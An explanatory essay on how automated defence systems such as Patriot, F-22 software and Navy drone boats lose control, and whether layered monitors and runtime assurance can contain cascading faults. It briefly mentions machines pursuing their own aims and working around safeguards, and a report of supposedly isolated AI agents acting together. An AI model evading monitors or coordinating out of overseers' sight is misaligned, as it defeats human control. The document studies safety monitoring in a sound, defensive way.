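# Loss of control in automated defence systems, and whether layers of monitoring machines can prevent it

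## Automated defence systems and the idea of machines that watch machines

An automated defence system is a military system whose software detects, tracks, assigns or engages targets with little or no human action at each step. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries.

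Armed forces automate these weapons because there is little time to respond to an attack. Britain's Rapier launches a missile six seconds after detecting a target. Active protection systems, which shield a tank by intercepting incoming projectiles, have far less time. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. Nobody can approve a shot that quickly, so an army that wants this protection has to let software fire. The software may then make a mistake, and the error could spread to other systems before anyone intervenes. One proposed solution is to have other machines monitor these systems.

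### One engagement, step by step

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, is a convenient example. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of working with it as an engineering psychologist. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot's operating modes with those of Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart.

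An engagement begins when the radar sends out radio pulses and picks up an echo. Software combines successive echoes into a track, which is a moving point with a position, a speed and a course. It then classifies the object by what it is and whose it is, using fairly crude criteria, mostly trajectory and velocity. In Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at close range, the software checks whether the object is getting nearer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between two preset limits. Missile-defence systems often add a radio query called identification, friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply identifies the object as friendly. A missing reply does not show whether it is hostile, because an enemy bomber and a friendly jet with a broken transponder would both fail to answer.

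Next, the software ranks the threats and assigns a weapon. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and may recommend letting it fall if nothing of value is there. The weapon then fires or waits. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the same equipment launches unless an operator halts it, so doing nothing allows the launch. The last step is to assess whether the target is still flying and needs another shot.

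On the accounts of Hawley and CSET, the work in Patriot divides roughly like this:

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the object and forms a track | Watches |
| Classification | Labels the track friend, unknown or hostile, if automatic identification is on | Assigns the label by hand, or adds outside information |
| Assignment | Ranks the threats | Picks the target in semi-automatic mode, watches in automatic |
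| Firing, semi-automatic | Prepares the shot and waits | Approves |
| Firing, automatic | Fires when preset conditions hold | May veto |
| Flight and assessment | Follows missile and target | May abort the missile in flight, judges the result |

The campaign group Human Rights Watch developed the usual terms for human control of these weapons. A human is in the loop when the weapon can fire only on a person's command, on the loop when it can fire by itself but a supervisor can override it, and out of the loop when nobody takes part in choosing or striking the target. Of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 50 that only advised an operator and 49 that could engage without an operator's direct involvement, most of them under supervision. They could not classify another 31 from open sources. The terms describe a supervisor's ability to intervene and don't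 show whether he or she would do so in time.

### Faults, failures and loss of control

A fault is a defect in code, data or hardware, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when something triggers it. For example, a technician might leave out a digit when setting the upper speed limit in Phalanx. The fault may cause no harm for months. The failure occurs when a missile faster than the mistaken limit arrives and the gun does not fire.

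Loss of control is a state in which a system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot correct or stop it in time. The term does not imply that the machine intends anything, as an incident recounted by Hawley shows. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, and commanders afterwards kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

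An Army board later found that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and he has never believed that the crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18. The board's finding implies that the crew still had control and failed to use it, while Hawley's view implies that they had lost it. Either way, this was an unintended engagement, the use of force against something the operators did not mean to attack.

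The incident is also a clear example of tight coupling, in which parts are linked so closely that one event leads to the next with no opportunity to intervene. "Ready" led directly to "fire", and a separate firing command between the two would have loosened the coupling.

Self-modification means any change a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory or rules after approval. For example, a recognition program would be modifying itself if it kept adjusting its template of a tank based on what its camera recorded in the field. A sailor resetting the speed limits on Phalanx does not count as self-modification, because a person makes the change and can record it. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that deployed target-recognition software could not learn new targets, and that developers were using machine learning for this purpose only in experiments.

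Malfunction and unintended change differ from two other dangers often discussed alongside them: hostile hacking, in which an enemy takes over a system or feeds it false data, and a machine that pursues its own aims and might therefore work around its safeguards. The F-18 loss involved neither. Malfunction and hacking can overlap, however. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, lists data poisoning among the ways an adversary could exploit autonomous weapons, and a poisoned data set can cause the same defect as a carelessly prepared one. But a malfunction does not involve an adversary who adapts to the defence.

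Human error can also cause wrongful shots. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew mistook it for a descending fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. A machine monitoring Aegis would have found no error to correct.

### The proposal

One machine does the work, and a second checks it and steps in when it goes wrong. A third checks either the second or the whole arrangement, and designers can add more if they think it worthwhile. Each checking machine is a monitor, a separate device or program that observes a machine and can warn, restrict, replace or stop it. For example, a second computer might recalculate where a rocket will land and raise an alarm when its answer differs from the first computer's. A layer is one monitor or barrier in a series, meant to catch what the earlier ones missed.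 Air defences already have modest layers. Operators load the flight paths of airliners so that the software can mark zones where it is safe to fire, and if a friendly aircraft strays into such a zone, the IFF query can still identify it.

The errors a third machine can catch depend on its job. Suppose the second machine uses a different sensor to check every track that the first labels hostile. The third might occasionally send the second dummy tracks to confirm that it still raises the alarm. That would reveal a monitor that had stopped working, but not an error that the first two machines share. Alternatively, the third might count the missiles fired, without using the labels, and halt the battery when it fires more than any plausible raid would require. That would catch some shared errors, but only after several shots.

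Published proposals of this type mostly come from outside the military. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with markets of AI agents, argues that prevention alone will miss novel failures. It therefore makes real-time monitoring the third layer of a larger defence, and it includes "circuit breakers" that halt activity automatically. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into a real-time layer, where an overseer can halt, modify or override a single output, and a systemic layer, where developers watch for drift over many tasks and retrain the system. Both proposals keep people somewhere in the stack, so a stack made entirely of machines would go further than either.

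A monitoring layer can warn, restrict, replace or stop what it monitors, and these actions differ a good deal in force. Airliners use the two milder ones, warning and restricting, though there the software monitors the pilot. Boeing's "soft" limits warn a pilot who is about to leave the safe range of flight and can be overridden, while Airbus's "hard" limits restrict what the controls will do. Replacement goes further. In runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor switches control from a complex controller to a safe backup when a limit is near. Stopping the machine is the bluntest action. Israel's Trophy, an active protection system, reportedly shuts down on an unmanned vehicle if the link to its remote operator fails, which prevents an unsupervised shot but leaves the vehicle unprotected.

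### How much is automated in late 2026

Automated defence now extends beyond a single gun with a single computer to software that links many sensors and weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, emphasises this software, which merges many feeds into one picture, keeps friendly drones out of each other's way and assigns tasks. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers and now takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and civilian reports. The American version, Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026, though its makers built it for intelligence and targeting, not to run thousands of drones at once. A typical drone strike in Ukraine takes a crew of three to six, and people still decide whether to engage. The software's reach matters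 most for loss of control, because a wrong label in a shared picture is available to every weapon that draws on it.

Most of the drones depend on a continuous radio link. If jamming or a hill blocks it, most of them fall or drift off course. Armies therefore want more of the work done on board, and in Ukraine automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. It is harder to say how far this has gone. The CSIS paper states that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and names Russia's V2U as the closest, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The paper also argues for faster American adoption, so its account of Russia's lead deserves some caution. However autonomous it is, a drone built to keep flying without its link also flies out of reach of any monitor on the ground.

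American policy is moving the same way. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Gainey, head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, called for future defences accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without human involvement, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all US forces. New commands are rare, and the last was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

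In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still only a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the deadlines from a memo of 30 November: talks with Congress by the end of December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. She writes that a new command needs a statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and that only the special budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would authorise a similar body, but negotiators were still working on the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

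### Where opinion divides

Supporters of layered monitoring accept that no one can write faultless code for something as complicated as an automated defence system. They argue that a monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly, and that each further layer catches some of the errors the previous one missed.

Critics answer that layers of monitoring cause accidents of their own. Every monitor adds code, links and alarms, and it can fail or mislead the people who rely on it. Critics can point out that commanders added a precaution after the Tornado was shot down, and that it was in force when the F-18 was shot down.

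Others hold that preventing loss of control must depend mainly on people and on limits to what the machines may do. ARI contends that supervision "on the loop" collapses into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because operators trust the machine too readily and have too little time. If so, the limits must provide much of the protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, reserves for people the authority over a system's purpose, accountability for what it does, and the power to stop it.

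Much of the dispute over layered monitoring is factual, beginning with whether the layers fail independently or one cause can defeat several at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that models which certify other models lose the independence that makes a check informative. Different and simpler kinds of check can restore much of that independence, provided someone measures it rather than assuming it. Speed also matters, because a military system may act without communications, beside allied systems and faster than a commander can intervene, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes. A monitor fast enough to keep up may also be fast enough to shut down a defence that was working. The remaining dispute is over whether a monitor stays reliable as the machine changes, since engineers approve it against the machine as it was on the day of the test, and that test may no longer apply after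 an update or a season of learning in the field.

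## How a coding fault turns into a chain reaction

In a chain reaction, one system's wrong output triggers wrong actions in others. A coding fault can spread harm in four ways. A small error can grow inside one program until the program fails. One system can pass a bad message to another, which acts on it. Every aircraft or battery in a fleet can carry the same fault and fail under the same conditions. The automated forces of two opponents can also react to each other so quickly that one mistake grows into a battle. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a "flash war".

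Only bad messages and flash wars are chain reactions in the strict sense, because a growing error or a shared fault does not need one system to set off another. But a growing error can produce the wrong output that starts a chain, and a shared fault can start several chains at once. Growing errors, bad messages and shared faults have all caused failures in military systems, while flash wars have only been predicted.

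### A small error that grows inside one program

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, defended the air base. Its computer had been running for more than 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to an error in how the computer handled time.

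The computer's clock counted the tenths of a second since the battery's last start and stored the count as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be, the software had to convert that count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. Computers work in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits (0.0001100110011...) repeat forever, but Patriot's arithmetic registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the rest. The value it used was too small by about 0.000000095.

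An error of that size is harmless by itself, but it entered the calculation once for every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the calculated time was a third of a second behind. GAO worked out how the error grew:

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the tracking window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
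| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second mattered because of how Patriot tracks a target. The radar first searches its whole beam. Once it finds something that moves like a Scud, the software calculates a small region, the range gate, where the object should appear next. The software then processes only echoes from that region and treats an object that appears there as a confirmed Scud. The calculation uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in time moves the gate away from the missile. A Scud flies at about Mach 5, so it covers several hundred metres in a third of a second.

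The officials in charge of Patriot's software told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. Israeli batteries had recorded a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had run for five times that long, and its range gate was nearly 700 metres out of position.

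The error did little harm in the role for which engineers had designed Patriot. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to run for only a few hours at one site before moving on. In Saudi Arabia, the error led to a failure because Patriot stayed at one site, ran for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast.

The Army's Patriot project office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials assumed that other users ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time, but they corrected the calculation anyway and released new software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without defining "very long". They had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, which would have taken a single multiplication.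 The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and that no one installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. The two dates are compatible if the tape then spent two days in transit within the country, and GAO attributes the delay to wartime transport.

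The crew's ignorance of the 20-hour limit probably mattered more than the lack of new software. Restarting Patriot takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets its clock to zero, so a crew that knew the limit could have kept the battery accurate by restarting it every few hours. Installing the new software meant shutting down for at least an hour or two.

A monitoring device exposed the fault. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to connect the portable ones available to them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did connect them, and the recorded data revealed the drift. A live monitor could also have detected it, but only if it had its own accurate clock, because a second computer that converted time in the same way would have made the same error.

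The Patriot error at Dhahran grew by the same amount every hour, and the failure did not spread beyond one battery. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), an overview of reliability in AI agents, warns that a small mistake early in a long task can also build up without the user noticing, but it gives no measurements. If the warning is right, such errors would be harder to forecast than Patriot's steadily growing one.

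### A bad message between linked systems

When systems share data, the receiver usually acts on any correctly formatted message. A launcher therefore treats a false track as it would a true one if the two look identical. In 2003, a false missile track prompted an order to batteries in automatic mode, after which a Patriot fired and destroyed an American F-18.

Xing and Lin expect errors to travel mainly upwards, from hardware and data to the software that makes decisions, because decisions depend on everything beneath them. In air defence, an error would pass from the radar to the track, then to the shared picture, and then to the weapon. They recommend checkpoints where these layers meet. For example, a planning program would accept a recognition model's output only if the model's confidence passed a threshold, and would otherwise refer the case to a person. That should stop low-confidence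 messages, but not a wrong message with a high confidence score or one that somebody sent by mistake.

A mistaken command seems to have caused an accident with a US Navy drone boat off California on 23 June 2025. Support boats were towing drones out of Channel Islands Harbor for a test when one drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past its tow boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson cited a preliminary investigation and blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not respond when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

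The fullest account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post, quotes at length. She identifies the drone as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies. It ran autonomy software from the contractor L3Harris, which crews were supposed to leave off until the boats were well out to sea. A safety lock was meant to enforce this. In Manson's account, the accident unfolded as follows:

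1. An operator on the dock sent the drone a message by mistake, and the message released the safety lock.
2. The drone went into autonomy mode, in which it had to stay 80 metres away from every other object.
3. It sped off, still tied to the towboat, then alternately accelerated and slowed while swinging from side to side across the towboat's bow.
4. The towboat capsized. The drone turned back towards it at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.

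The captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another captain put his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up. About three minutes had passed since the drone first moved.

If this account is right, the software mostly did what its rules required. Keeping 80 metres away is sensible at sea, but a boat on a tow rope can't do it. A monitor that checked whether the software was following its rules might have raised no alarm before the towboat capsized, while one that checked whether the drone was under tow could have kept the engine off.

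In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, rode over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story on 20 August. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat from the footage as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the other as a GARC.

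Reuters attributes the June and July accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Its source for this explanation is one unnamed person with direct knowledge. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Neither the unit nor L3Harris explained the pause, and L3Harris defended its product.

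Reuters does not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. A warning may have arrived late or not at all, and a missing message can do as much damage as a wrong one. But one system's failure can also affect another when the two exchange no messages, as when a stalled boat blocks another boat's path.

The July test also illustrates how hard it can be to diagnose a fault, since officials were still working on the stalled boat when the other one hit it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that components of a complex system share many connections, so it may not be clear which of them has gone wrong.

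After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently. In the passage Isegoria quotes, Manson adds that the people running Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. A mistaken command to an armed boat could do far more harm than capsizing a tug. By July 2026 US forces had used three Corsairs to strike Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas, and the Navy had held its first live-fire exercise with the GARC, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

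### The same fault in every copy of a fleet

On 10 February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters left Hawaii for the Japanese island of Okinawa, on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way through the 12-hour flight, their satellite navigation and communications began to fail. Several pilots restarted their systems, and one reached the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, by radio, but the problem persisted. The jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

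According to Time, the jets carried 1.7 million lines of code, and none of them covered crossing the International Date Line, where the calendar jumps by a day. Satellite navigation depends on exact dates and times. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force did not confirm it as the cause. It acknowledged a software problem in the navigation system but gave no details, citing operational security. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) also places the failure at the crossing, so the date line is a well-reported cause.

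Reports differ on how many aircraft turned back. FlightGlobal gave the number as 12. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) gives 12 as the size of the whole deployment, while The Honolulu Advertiser puts six on the affected flight. Six is probably right, since it comes from a later article written after the Air Force had released more details. The reported date also varies. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force account written on Okinawa, gives 11 February, which was the date on the Japanese side of the International Date Line.

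The jets failed on the same flight because they all carried the same code across the same line. None of them had to send another a bad message. Spare jets don't protect against this kind of fault, because they have it too. The tankers, an older and entirely different aircraft, kept working and led the fighters home.

The Patriot batteries also shared a fault, a clock error, but they did not all fail together because they had been running for different lengths of time. A battery in Israel could show the drift after eight hours, which gave the Army a chance to warn the others. The F-22s all reached the condition that triggered their fault together, so no earlier flight had revealed it.

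Shared code makes repair quicker. Time reported that Lockheed Martin had a patch within 48 hours and that the Air Force began fixing roughly 87 jets. Cole reported that the general in charge of the deployment's host command called the fault "a minor issue". It may have been minor to repair, but it had disabled systems on several of the Air Force's most advanced fighters at once. A fleet that met the same fault in combat might not have had 48 hours or a tanker to follow.

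A whole fleet may also fail because its vehicles depend on the same outside service. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The boats had no coding fault, but they all relied on the same link. A Navy safety report on tests that April had already found that Starlink performed poorly when several vehicles used it at once. If a remote monitor also relies on that link, an outage cuts off both the monitor and the controls.

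### Action and reaction between opposing forces

The term "flash war" comes from "flash crash", the sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another. UNIDIR lists a flash war among the inadvertent interactions that could cause an autonomous weapon to fail.

Suppose two navies keep armed drone boats near a disputed strait, with software that may return fire without human approval. A boat on one side misreads a sharp turn as an attack and shoots. The other side's software detects a real shot and fires back, as its programmers intended. The first side's boats are now under real attack, so they return fire. Only the first shot came from a fault. After that, the software on both sides is working correctly on accurate data, so a monitor that looks for malfunctions won't find any.

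Testing each system separately is not enough. Xing and Lin argue that a group of AI agents can produce a result nobody intended even when each agent behaves as designed, and that some of these effects appear only at full scale. An armed force cannot test its systems together with an opponent's secret software, as a developer who owns all the agents could. UNIDIR adds that hidden interactions can create feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly, and inferring them takes time.

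*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state commits an act it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which it intends the act but doesn't know that it crosses an opponent's red line. A flash war would begin with an accidental shot. The replies would be closer to inadvertent escalation, because commanders would have chosen the rules for returning fire without knowing where those rules would lead.

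The same paper argues that the need to fight at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automation too readily could raise the risk of unintended escalation. The risk is likely to be uneven, it adds, because a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike has more reason to accept dangerous forms of automation. But Horowitz and colleagues also think that automation, used properly, can reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

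Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war, and wrote that accidents had often increased tension between countries without leading to escalation. The false missile warnings at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, led to no attack. But in those cases people decided how to respond to the alarm, so they provide little evidence about forces in which software handles every step from alarm to response. The record is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on whether people will keep making that decision.

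Today's weapons also make the full sequence harder to start than the drone-boat example suggests. An air defence that shoots down an incoming missile does not attack whoever launched it, so the exchange can end there. A flash war requires both sides to have weapons within range of each other that automatically strike back at the attacker, without waiting for approval. Drone crews in Ukraine still generally approve strikes first, so these conditions are only partly met, though that could change as more targeting software runs on the drones themselves.

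None of the accidents at Dhahran, over the Pacific or off California involved an opponent's automated weapons. The statement that no accidental war is known dates from 2019. It also does not rule out that automated forces have exchanged a few shots by mistake, because a brief skirmish would not count as a war and governments might not publicise one.

### The arithmetic of spread

A simple model shows why some chains fade and others grow. Let R be the average number of further wrong actions that each wrong action triggers directly. One initial error leads on average to R more, each of those leads to another R, and so on. The expected total, including the initial error, is:

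1 + R + R² + R³ + ...

When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the expected total number of wrong actions is 1/(1 − R). That total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A small increase in R therefore adds far more wrong actions when R is close to 1 than when it is low.

If R, the average number of further errors that each error causes, is 1 or more, the expected total number of errors has no finite limit. When R is 3, for example, one error leads on average to 3 more, then 9, then 27. A chain may still die out early by chance, and a real one must stop when it runs out of systems or ammunition.

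A monitor that catches a share c of the wrong actions before they can trigger others reduces R to R(1 − c). If R is 3, the monitor has to bring 3(1 − c) below 1, which means catching more than two thirds of them:

| Share caught when R = 3 | R with the monitor | Expected total of wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No limit |
| 50% | 1.5 | No limit |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

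This gives the supporters of layered monitoring a good argument. A monitor can miss one error in five and still keep the chain short. Further layers help if they catch different errors. Two monitors that each catch half of the errors independently bring R down from 3 to 0.75, for an expected total of 4. If both miss exactly the same half, the second adds nothing, so R stays at 1.5 and the chain still grows.

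The model leaves out shared faults, among other things. On the F-22 flight, no jet caused another to fail, so R was effectively zero, yet several jets failed. If a shared fault produces six errors at once, the expected total is 6/(1 − R), and a monitor that blocks messages between aircraft cannot reduce the initial six.

R is an average, so it can also hide the worst case. R is 0.5 if every second error triggers one more. It is also 0.5 if 99 errors in 100 trigger nothing and the hundredth triggers 50, perhaps because it is a wrong label in a picture that every weapon shares. The expected total is 2 errors in both cases, including the first, but a commander would have much more reason to fear the second. The model also treats all wrong actions alike, so a misplaced track counts as much as a missile fired by mistake.

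R is also hard to estimate. It can rise during a raid, when operators are busy and more weapons are in automatic mode, and it depends on connections that designers may not know about. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated AI agents had acted together in July. The accidents described above are too few and too different to give a value of R for any military system.

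Finally, the model leaves out time and assumes that the monitor catches an error before the error can trigger anything else. Suppose that R is 3, each step takes one second, and the monitor needs just over five seconds to recognise and block a wrong action. By the time it blocks the first one, the expected number of wrong actions has reached 364.

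## The view that layered monitoring works

Safety engineers often have to put software they cannot fully check into machines that can kill people. They reason that nobody needs to prove a complex machine safe if a simple, well-checked one can overrule it in time. The computer scientist Lui Sha gave this idea its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system because it performs better, and a simple controller is kept as a backup because engineers understand it. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose new flight software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

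Simplex is one kind of runtime assurance. In their tutorial on the subject, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that civil aviation tolerates the worst failures only if they are "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show that an aircraft meets that standard by flying it and counting the failures. Engineers have to reason from the design instead, which is feasible for simple code but rarely for a large neural network.

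A monitor can be simple because checking an action is often easier than choosing one. Software that plans a drone's route has to account for fuel, wind and the purpose of the flight, while a monitor may only need to check whether the drone is about to leave its permitted area. The monitor does not inspect the planner's internal workings. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification whenever the controller changes. But they present runtime assurance as a source of extra confidence and still want some evidence that the main controller is safe.

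### How control passes to the backup and returns

The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. In a basic Simplex design, each cycle runs like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor calculates where that action would take the machine by the next step.
3. The decision logic applies the switching condition. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that new position, the action goes through unchanged.
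4. If it could not, the decision logic discards the action and gives control to the backup controller, which has a safe response ready.
5. The backup keeps control until a release condition holds.

The monitor can check in two ways whether recovery is still possible. For a simple machine, engineers can work out in advance every combination of position and speed from which it can recover, and the monitor looks up the current one. A complicated machine has too many combinations for that, so its monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre at each step and checks that it ends in a safe state, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

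Simulation also lets engineers use a backup they don't completely trust. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the machine can follow the last one that the monitor approved.

If the main controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may repeat the same action, and control then switches back and forth. Engineers call this chatter, and it can wear out the machinery. Many designs therefore keep the backup in charge for a fixed time, until the machine reaches a particular state, or until a person has looked at the problem. After a coding fault, waiting for a person seems wise, because the fault is probably still there. Other designs avoid the abrupt switch by changing each unsafe command just enough to make it safe, but they need more computation.

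### Why the switch must come early

Hobbs and colleagues explain the difference between a constraint set and a safe set with the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine has not yet broken its limit. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the machine can stay within the limit from then on. The car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it has left the safe set because it is certain to. A monitor that waits for the car to leave the constraint set will not act until the moment of impact.

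The edge of the safe set follows from the braking distance. A car travelling at *v* metres per second, whose brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second, needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. Suppose that *a* is 8, a reasonable value for a dry road, and that up to 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes take effect, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the brakes need time to respond.

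| Speed | Braking distance | Distance from the wall at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 6 m | 10 m |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 25 m | 33 m |
| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 56 m | 68 m |
| 144 km/h (40 m/s) | 100 m | 116 m |

At 72 km/h, the brakes must take effect at least 25 metres from the wall to stop the car in time. If they take effect at 20 metres, a quarter of a second later, the car hits the wall at 32 km/h. No single switching distance works for every speed, since a monitor that always switched at 33 metres would act far too late at 144 km/h and earlier than necessary at 36 km/h.

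The calculation also assumes that the brakes work as well as the engineers expect. On a wet road the car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, and it would hit the wall at about 51 km/h if the monitor switched at 33 metres. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee derived from a model fails when the real machine differs enough from the model. Engineers can allow for a range of road conditions and switch earlier, but then the monitor will sometimes brake when it doesn't need to.

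### The F-16's ground collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, in another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, reports that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

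Unlike the recorded voice and the instructor, Auto GCAS did not need a conscious pilot. But human help is sometimes enough. On 8 December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out in a hard manoeuvre and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, but his wingman's repeated calls woke him in time.

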